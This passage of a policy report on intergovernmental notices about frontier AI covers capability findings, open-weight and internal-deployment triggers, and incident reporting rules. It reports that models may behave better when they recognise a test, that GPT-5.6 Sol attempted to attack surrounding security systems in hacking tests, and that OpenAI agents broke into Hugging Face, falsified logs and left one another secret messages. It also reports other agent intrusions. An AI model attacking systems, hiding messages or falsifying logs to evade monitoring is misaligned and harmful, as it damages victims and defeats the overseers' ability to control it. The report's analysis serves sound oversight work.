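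A model that recognises a test could also look safer than it is. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra may follow its instructions better, as OpenAI believes, but a model that recognised the test would produce the same result.

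Findings can also change after a model's release. According to the change log in Astra's system card, OpenAI's report of its test results, the company added results from updated alignment evaluations on 22 September, nearly three weeks after release (OpenAI, 2026). Notices therefore need to allow for later updates, as they do under the nuclear accident convention.

### Automation of AI research

If AI systems could do most of the work of improving AI, one country's lead might grow faster than others could respond. This makes research automation an obvious candidate for a notice, but the companies define it very differently.

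Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, with AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this refers to the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. OpenAI's Critical level requires an agent better than human research scientists, or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company progressing at three times its earlier pace could exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold test.

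Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This is a self-reported figure, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. It also measures a share of the work, which is different from speed. If AI completed a share p of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go faster by a factor of

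1 ÷ (1 − p).

With p = 0.26, the pace increases by a factor of 1.35. In this simple model, AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise what the AI does, or larger, because cheap AI labour lets a company attempt projects it would have skipped.

An outside review by METR came closer to measuring pace. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report from November 2026. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI.

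This sounds like the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but it compares progress with the previous year, while the policy's baseline is 2018–2024. METR's estimate also covers only tasks with clear instructions, not capabilities as a whole. Two honest officials could read the same review and disagree about whether a notice was due.

It also takes time to show that a faster pace has lasted. Suppose a company's score on some index normally rises by 12 points a year, or 3 points a quarter. If its pace doubles, the score rises by 6 points in the next quarter. An error of one point in each of the scores at the start and end of the quarter could account for 2 of the 3 extra points, so one quarter's data would not be enough to confirm the change. The notice would probably arrive six months or more after the change began.

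Reaching the threshold has few fixed consequences even inside Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments". A government waiting for a visible step, such as a pause, might never see one.

A dated event may work better than a measure of pace. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the company adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Amodei wants US law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait ends on an exact date, which a company could report in advance.

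*Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider can audit the 14-day rule. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. This is a strong objection to relying on such a notice alone. Governments could combine the notice with quarterly figures on research automation and have an outside evaluator with access to the company, such as METR, judge whether the pace has doubled against a fixed baseline.

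### Whether governments would share a finding

Capability findings are among the facts states have most reason to keep secret. A model that can break into hardened systems is useful to an intelligence service, and a rival that saw a notice about it would learn that it exists and perhaps which company to spy on. The US government has already treated such models as sensitive. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5, the more capable of the two, to approved US users.

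MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe these restrictions in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the two governments to exchange testing methods and safety techniques, and to leave red lines and release restrictions until after a period of confidence-building. But they allow for a possible commitment to contact the other side about an "extraordinary or urgent development" between meetings. A finding like the one on Astra would fit that description.

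The case for sharing is that a rival may fear a secret finding more than a published one. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of US–China talks on AI risk to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could protect their systems. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request. Beijing therefore knew that the model existed but had no way to test it. A foreign government can often test a model itself once it is generally available.

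The Mythos and Astra cases also weaken the argument for secrecy, because the developers announced the findings themselves. A notice giving only the level and the date would have revealed nothing not already public. The harder case is a company or state laboratory that finds the same ability and publishes nothing. Its government would gain from silence and run little risk of discovery, as governments do in the first days of a disease outbreak.

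How much a government gives up by disclosing a finding also depends on the subject. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to build biological weapons, so each has an interest in hearing early that a model could help novices do so, particularly if the model's weights may become public. Cyber capabilities are useful to states as well as criminals, and a government may want to use a new one before it warns anyone. Research automation directly affects which country leads in AI, and outsiders can see very little of it. An agreement could therefore begin with biological findings, require only the level and date for cyber findings, and leave research automation to periodic reports until both governments accept a way to measure it.

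## Releases, open weights and internal deployment as triggers

A release is easier to write into an agreement than a capability finding because it changes who can use a model on a specific date. But public release, open-weight publication and internal deployment need separate triggers. A company cannot recall published weights the way it can cut off access to its own servers, and its staff may use a model for months before any customer sees it.

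### The dates of a public release

A notice of a general release sent on launch day gives foreign governments only information that is already in the news. A notice is more useful if it arrives before launch, or if the release is limited and foreign officials cannot test the model themselves.

Claude Mythos Preview shows why limited releases matter. Anthropic opened the model only to selected organisations in April 2026 and, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, was still keeping it out of general release in mid-November. A trigger tied to general release would have produced no notice for more than seven months.

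GPT-6 Astra came out in stages. OpenAI first described the unreleased model's cyber capabilities on 7 August. On 3 September it opened the model to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow over the coming days. It reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Two officials could honestly give different dates for the release of Astra, so an agreement has to define each one:

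- The announcement is the developer's first public statement that the model exists.
- A limited release begins when someone outside the company can first use the model for their own work.
- A general release begins when any member of the public in at least one country can use the model on standard terms, under whatever name.
- An open-weight publication happens when people who owe the developer no confidentiality can first download the full weights.

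The words "for their own work" exclude outside testers. The organisations with access to Mythos Preview used it to secure their own systems, so under this definition they received a limited release. California's SB 53 similarly excludes from its definition of deployment giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

The words "under whatever name" are there because of Ox Alpha, a model that became popular on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, before anyone had said who made it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai later confirmed it was GLM-5.3 Flash. A notice triggered by the official launch would have come after the public was already using the model.

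Companies can withdraw a model they host on their own servers, though this disrupts customers. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Because a government can still act after a hosted release, the notification rule for these releases can be lenient. Notice by the day of a limited release would be enough, and a general release would need none unless the model had reached a listed capability level. Governments are unlikely to announce that they have given a model to their own intelligence services, so the agreement should openly exempt such access.

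### Open weights and the time before them

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) points out that once people have modified published weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. Another government needs notice before the release if it is to do anything, such as testing the model, warning the operators of vulnerable systems or asking for a delay.

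The French company Mistral gave a long lead time before releasing a model's weights, though it had no duty to. It opened Mistral Large 4 to the public through an API on 6 October 2026 and said that the weights would follow on 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). It released them two days late, on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). For 23 days, foreign governments could therefore use the model, but nobody outside the company could download it.

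Two Chinese developers left similar gaps before releasing weights that summer. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule according to Cheung and Wang. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

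| Model | Launch or announcement | Weights due | Weights published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 or 28 July (accounts differ) | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | Late August | About 14 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | 27 October | 29 October | 23 days |

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before its weights were released. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the worst outcome the benchmark measures, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on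 a company network, it reached step 17 on average and gained full control in one of ten attempts. A week was therefore long enough for a first assessment, though the overall cyber score was based on a single benchmark.

The assessment depended on Moonshot opening the model to users before it published the weights. Developers can also publish weights without such a preview. Z.ai released Ox Alpha's weights in the same week that it identified the model as its own, so nobody outside the company could have known they were coming.

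Lead time also helps defenders. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also warned affected organisations before it released the weights. Fixing that many flaws in 14 days would require 174 repairs a day, mostly by volunteers, so 14 days is a short lead time if a model has found many new vulnerabilities.

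A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little. Few people have enough computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security, the engineer said, and the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. This argument was stronger for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, than it is for Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion. Mistral released a compressed version of its model that runs on four Nvidia chips, which a small company can rent.

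### What the developer should announce about the weights

Mistral continued reinforcement learning for three weeks after previewing its model, then published the updated version. The company reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41% in that time. A notice based on the preview would have described a model well behind the best open-weight competitor, GLM-5.3, which scored 40%, although the published model was slightly ahead of it.

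NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its evaluation of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 that users can get around the safeguards of such models when they run them on their own hardware. Mistral reports that its final model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but that rate may not hold once the model is published. The tests that support a notice should therefore measure what the model can do without its safeguards.

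The most relevant comparison for an open-weight model is with the models people can already download. A new model that is much weaker than those gives an attacker nothing new. A trigger could cover any model that scores at least two-thirds as high as the best published weights on a listed test of dangerous capabilities. Terminal-Bench tests coding, so it would not be on that list, but its scores show how the margin would work. The best published weights scored 40%, which puts the threshold at about 27%. Mistral's preview scored 28%, so it would have narrowly qualified three weeks before the model took the lead. If the trigger had covered only models that beat the record, the duty to notify would have arisen during the final weeks of training, too late for much warning.

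> A developer must notify its home government at least 21 days before publishing a model's weights if the model scores, or the developer expects it to score, at least two-thirds as high as the best published weights on a listed test. The government must pass the notice on within seven days. The developer may publish up to 14 days after the planned date without correcting the notice, but not before that date. It must repeat the tests on the final weights and report any large change before publication.

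Under this rule, Mistral's notice to the French government would have been due on 6 October, the day of its public preview, and other governments would have been notified by 13 October. As with missile launches, the two-day delay would have needed no correction. Moonshot and Z.ai, the two Chinese companies, would have had to tell their government about a model before announcing it. Moonshot's deadline would have been 6 July, ten days before it announced Kimi K3, and it could not have published a day early. Z.ai's would have been 7 August, a week before its announcement.

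### Release categories and official controls in China

Z.ai's delay was, as far as Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified holding back weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and it has developed a release framework with Z.ai. Lee and Hedlin describe its three categories:

| Category | What the developer does |
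|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the model in full |
| Yellow | Releases in stages, gives structured access to approved researchers, or offers the model only through an API while it evaluates the weights |
| Red | Suspends the release until a review |

Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 much like a yellow model, since it restricted the sensitive hacking functions to vetted security partners and published the weights later. A yellow or red classification would be a convenient trigger because the developer makes it on a specific date, before releasing the weights, and would not have to disclose its test scores. But Lee and Hedlin call the framework incipient and give no scores that separate the colours. A developer could avoid a notice by classifying its model as green, so the classification can add to a test-based trigger but not replace it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a similar graded approach,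 in which demonstrated safety and the context of use determine how openly a developer releases a model.

Chinese officials have also discussed limiting overseas access to the country's top AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July on meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks also covered unreleased models, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026), which summarises the original Reuters report. Reuters relied on three unnamed sources. Accounts differ on which agencies were involved. Cheung and Wang say that the Ministry of Commerce convened the companies, while Lee and Hedlin write that officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission visited the laboratories. These may have been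 separate meetings.

In October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft export-control list that covers 23 AI technologies. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), its thresholds include training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters, and a top-ten world position in relevant rankings. The controls would apply to the weights and source code of covered models, but not to services that foreigners use through an API or website. Public consultation ran until 15 November.

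The draft treats open-source models more leniently. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, it excludes material already in the public domain, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. A headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter described the rules as "not the end of open weight". Even an automatic licence would probably leave the government with a dated record before the weights were released, which is most of what Beijing would need to send a notice. However, this would provide little warning if the company could apply and publish on the same day.

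China's government has not settled its policy on open-weight models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi called in a July speech for encouraging open source and, in his next point, for ensuring security and control. The Chinese legal scholar Chen Bing has proposed simple filing for basic models, security assessments for frontier ones, and little or no publication of technology that bears on national security. Companies have become more cautious. By mid-November, Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release.

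The US government would have less information to pass on. The White House's voluntary review covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Cheung and Wang add that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. Washington could therefore promise to announce an American company's plan to publish a frontier model only if a new domestic rule required the company to report it.

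### Why internal deployment matters

A foreign government cannot see when a company starts using a new model to build the next one, because the same chips run in the same data centres whether they serve customers or staff.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued for oversight of internal deployment in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The report describes two main dangers. The first is loss of control. A model that pursues goals its developers did not intend could do more damage inside the company than outside, because it may have access to the company's code, computing power and training process. If it helps to build its successor, it could pass those goals on. The second is an undetected concentration of power. A company that automated much of its research could pull far ahead of competitors and governments while its public products gave little sign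 of it, leaving a few people in control of abilities that nobody else knew about.

Apollo also points out that society regulates dangerous work in other fields before a product reaches the market. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, for example, need safety controls even if they never sell anything. The report recommends that companies test models before internal use, set rules for who may use them and for what, and share selected information with governments. Apollo's argument about power was largely a forecast, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has since shown the danger of giving a model too much access. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how companies deploy models, which is where OpenAI's safeguards failed in that break-in.

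### What the law requires on internal use

SB 53 is the closest existing model for a domestic reporting duty. It requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they give the office in writing. Developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they review risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so companies can be fairly frank in them.

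These summaries describe risks over a period and need not include the date staff began using a particular model. If a company deployed a model internally on 2 January and reported at the end of March, the state would learn of it 12 weeks later, and the federal government might not learn of it at all.

The EU AI Act is harder to apply to internal use. Most of a developer's duties depend on placing a model on the European market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but excludes models that a company uses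 only for research and prototyping before placing them on the market. A company whose unreleased model writes much of its software could argue that this is development work, and the Commission could reply that the software supports a commercial service. A notice between governments should not depend on how a court would resolve that dispute.

### A trigger based on first large-scale use

Access to a new model spreads gradually within a company, so the drafter has to choose the point at which notification is required. First use is too early, because nearly every experimental model would qualify, and company-wide access is too late. A usable trigger has to depend on how much work the model does and how freely it can act.

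One possible unit is the agent-hour, an hour in which one copy of the model can run code, change files or use a network without a person approving each step. A rule could, for example, require notice once a new model had worked more than 10,000 agent-hours in a week, which equals about 60 agents running around the clock.

| Invented case | Agent-hours in a week | Notice at 10,000? | Notice at 5,000? |
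|---|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers use four agents each for 40 hours | 1,600 | No | No |
| Fifty agents run experiments for the next model around the clock | 8,400 | No | Yes |
| 700 agents take part in a one-day security test | 16,800 | Yes | Yes |
| 300 engineers use two agents each for 30 hours | 18,000 | Yes | Yes |

A trigger set at 10,000 agent-hours would miss the fifty agents that help build the next model, the use that most concerned Apollo. A threshold of 5,000 would cover them and still leave out a small trial. The security test has as many agents as the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, and it would reach 5,000 agent-hours in just over seven hours. It would count only if the rule covered tests, so the wording must explicitly include them.

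> A developer must notify its home government within seven days after a new model first exceeds 5,000 agent-hours of internal use in a week, including tests. This rule applies to models above the training threshold and to any model at a listed capability level. Later versions need a new notice only if they reach a new capability level. If the developer suspends internal use for safety reasons, it must report the suspension and the date use resumes.

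In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing internal use of one of its models and later restoring it, and in August it paused some internal work on Astra. If every start of internal use required a full notice, each restoration would require one too. A short update is better, because a company that faces heavy paperwork after a pause has a reason not to pause.

The agent-hour will not be a stable measure for long. If agents become twice as fast, the same threshold allows twice as much work. Counting the tokens they produce would not solve this, since Mistral's final model scored higher on Terminal-Bench than the preview while producing 30% fewer tokens. The parties would have to review the threshold every year. A company could also describe several models as one, or run the agents through a contractor, so the count should follow the weights across affiliates and contractors, as it does for training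 runs.

A notice due seven days after the event is slow, but internal use often grows faster than managers expect, so companies would find it hard to meet a fixed deadline for advance notice. Some could still give notice earlier. Anthropic's 14-day waiting rule, for example, would leave time for a notice before the company uses a new model in its research.

### Rivals and the launch calendar

Developers can object that two weeks' notice of a launch could lead a rival to bring its own forward or a foreign government to demand a delay. Events in June 2026 give both concerns some support. Invezz's *China's GLM-5.2 explained* (2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, presented GLM-5.2 as an alternative to closed frontier AI on 13 June, in the same week as Washington's order to Anthropic. Ten days later, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos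 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If a company's own government can delay a launch, a notice might encourage a second government to attempt the same.

But Z.ai did not need a confidential notice to choose its timing, because the dispute over Anthropic's models was public. Launches also cluster already. In a single newsletter on 19 November, the blogger Zvi covered new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Large developers watch one another closely enough that a notice would change their timing only slightly, provided the receiving government kept it confidential. Confidentiality is less certain in countries where officials and companies work closely together, so a notice should give a range of dates and omit the product's name.

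The objection is strongest for general releases of hosted models, where the launch date has commercial value and the recipient can soon test the model for itself. This is another reason not to require advance notice of most general releases. For internal deployment, secrecy matters more than launch timing, because a notice may reveal that a company has a new model months before it sells one. Sending the notice after deployment begins, with only the date and any listed capability level, reduces that risk but does not remove it.

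One purpose of giving notice of an open-weights release is to let the recipient ask for a delay. The agreement should state that the recipient has no veto, so the sender can refuse to wait. Missile launch notifications work the same way, since the other side can complain about a test but cannot forbid it. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a developer can also agree to wait and still publish.

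## Defining a serious AI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. California requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that this one "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The US government therefore could not have relied on California's rule to learn of the break-in and tell another government about it.

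### Which harms count

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident fairly broadly, as a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health (even of one person), serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

According to draft guidance that the European Commission published in September 2025, Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, while Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The EU has since postponed the Article 73 duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes. Article 55, which covers frontier models, already applies.

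California's definition is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
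- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

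Under this wording, a developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only once someone is hurt as a result, when a warning is of little use. The whistleblower part of the same law, which FindLaw reproduces, has a wider definition that also covers thefts that lead to property damage.

New York and Illinois define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. New York's first definition was broader. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, it included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Lawmakers replaced that text before the law took effect.

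China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government, as Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. That requirement has little to do with accidents, but China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, are more relevant. They cover harm to networks and data from almost any cause, including human error and software faults, and require whoever operates the damaged network to report it. If an American model disrupted a large Chinese hospital, the hospital would have to report the incident, so the Chinese government could learn of the damage before the American developer did.

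The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published definitions and a common reporting form for AI incidents, but its framework does not oblige anyone to report. The framework separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The European Commission wants reporting under the AI Act to match this framework where possible.

| Element | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois | China's cyber incident rules | OECD |
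|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | Death, injury, very large property damage | Outages, data leaks, financial loss | Much as in the EU, plus harm to communities |
| Level of harm | Serious harm to one person is enough | Any injury after theft of weights or loss of control; otherwise over 50 casualties or $1 billion | Four grades; duty begins at the second lowest, for example a leak of over a million people's data | Any harm, with a separate grade for serious incidents |
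| Near misses | Not included | Only some deception of the developer | Not included | Included as hazards |
| Cause | AI contributes directly or indirectly | Theft of weights, loss of control, or a material contribution by the model | Almost any cause | Development, use or malfunction of AI |
| Intent | Irrelevant | Irrelevant, except that "deceptive techniques" may imply it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

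Deception is hard to establish quickly. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents at Hugging Face might have deceived OpenAI, or might just have used every available means to finish their task. In late August, METR's investigation found that, besides falsifying logs, the agents had left one another secret messages. This strengthened the case for deception, but California's official had ruled the incident out more than two weeks earlier. Arnold and Llerena object that, under the definition, a developer may need an investigation to know whether it must file a report, even though the report is supposed to provide the facts for an investigation.

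Human intent causes a different problem between states. SB 53 excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activity, and governments would surely exempt their own cyber operations from an agreement on notices. A notice would therefore imply that the event was not a state operation. This is probably the most useful information in a notice for the recipient, and also the easiest to lie about. The trigger should depend on what the model did and what happened as a result, so that a government cannot delay a notice while it investigates intent.

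### Deadlines from one hour to 15 days

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets four deadlines for a developer's first report, depending on the type of harm. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, the developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, followed by a final report within 60 days. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause.

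| Rules | Clock starts | First report due | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Amended report allowed |
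| New York, from January 2027 | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Amended report allowed |
| China's cyber incident rules | Network operator discovers the incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Final report within 30 days |
| OECD | None | None | None |

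The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach but ten to report a death, perhaps because an intrusion can keep spreading. However, the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The law firm Latham & Watkins criticised it for leaving open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. A developer could argue that a break-in without lasting damage does not meet the AI Act's definition, and that the five-day deadline therefore does not apply.

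New York closed a gap in the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline before the law took effect. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she issued a memo under which the 72 hours would start once the developer had determined that an incident had occurred (reproduced in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A developer could have postponed the deadline by postponing the determination. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amends the act, adds a second starting point, when the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

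California's attorney general or emergency office may send a report made to the state on to the federal government but does not have to, according to the copy of the law on CounselStack, a legal research site. Before sending it, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

### Who reports, and why

Wei and Heim studied accident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to notices between governments, which Wei and Heim did not consider.

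| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim's framework | Choice for notices between governments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from accidents, or accountability for harm | Preventing a misreading |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their staff, governments | Developers and victims to the home government, which notifies the other state |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
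| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Harm events and some near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers; a political commitment for states |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with the developer's name optional |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Updates and answers to questions |

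The four levels of risk show how early a report could come. Suppose a developer has a model that sometimes ignores its limits, which is a hazard. Connecting the model to outside networks creates a situation in which the hazard could cause harm. If the model then enters a company's server but changes nothing and nobody suffers a loss, that is a near miss. If it deletes the company's records, that is a harm event.

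In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, about 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Reporting only harmful incidents would therefore leave out most of the evidence. These ratios come from medicine, and nobody knows whether the ratios for AI are similar.

Companies mostly report severe harm because the law requires it. Manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit an estimated 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. Reports from other people can still add a good deal of information. Aviation authorities receive reports of about 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, by one estimate. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of those reports and added details to another 7%. In a European poll, 81% of consumers who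 had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A government that waits for the public to report an AI incident may therefore hear nothing, unless the company offering the service has to pass complaints on.

People report more freely when the recipient cannot punish them. American aviation staff send voluntary reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the system has collected more than two million since 1975. But when the railways copied the system, also under NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI developers, who compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical data. This is a reason to make reporting mandatory but confidential. The interstate rule should also bar the recipient from using a notice as evidence against the sender,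 since Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely manage to pursue both learning and accountability.

Vague definitions help companies avoid reporting. American carmakers once resisted a regulator's requests for information by denying that the problems were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems. Narrow exemptions can also help companies avoid reporting. Some American states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. The exclusion in SB 53 for tests "designed to elicit" deception could become a similar loophole if developers describe their tests broadly enough.

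### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. The attackers carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, and it was at first unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

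On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May case in which agents hijacked a German website. Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access by its systems.

Another case, dating from 18 June, involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

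| Case | Began | First disclosure | Delay | California's definition | EU code | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI | 10 days until OpenAI's statement | No, according to the state | Arguable, as a cybersecurity breach | Incident |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April | 30 July, public | At least 91 days after the first | No | Arguable | Incident |
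| German website | May | September, by Reuters | More than three months | No | Arguable | Incident |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days | Only if someone was hurt or it met the deception test | Arguable | Incident or hazard |

New York's definition would give the same results as California's, but the New York law applies only from January 2027. China's cyber rules would have covered these cases only if the damaged networks had been in China and the harm had been large enough. The OECD's definitions fit every case but set no deadline. So no legal regime in the table clearly requires these events to be reported within a few days.

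Under a deadline of 72 hours from the start of the incident, Anthropic would have been at least 88 days late for its first case and OpenAI 81 days late for the Medicare case. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI learned of the Medicare case, its notice would have been between 7 and 37 days late, depending on which day in August it learned of the case. By the same measure, OpenAI's public statement on the Hugging Face case would have been two days early, but a public statement does not show that any foreign government received a notice.

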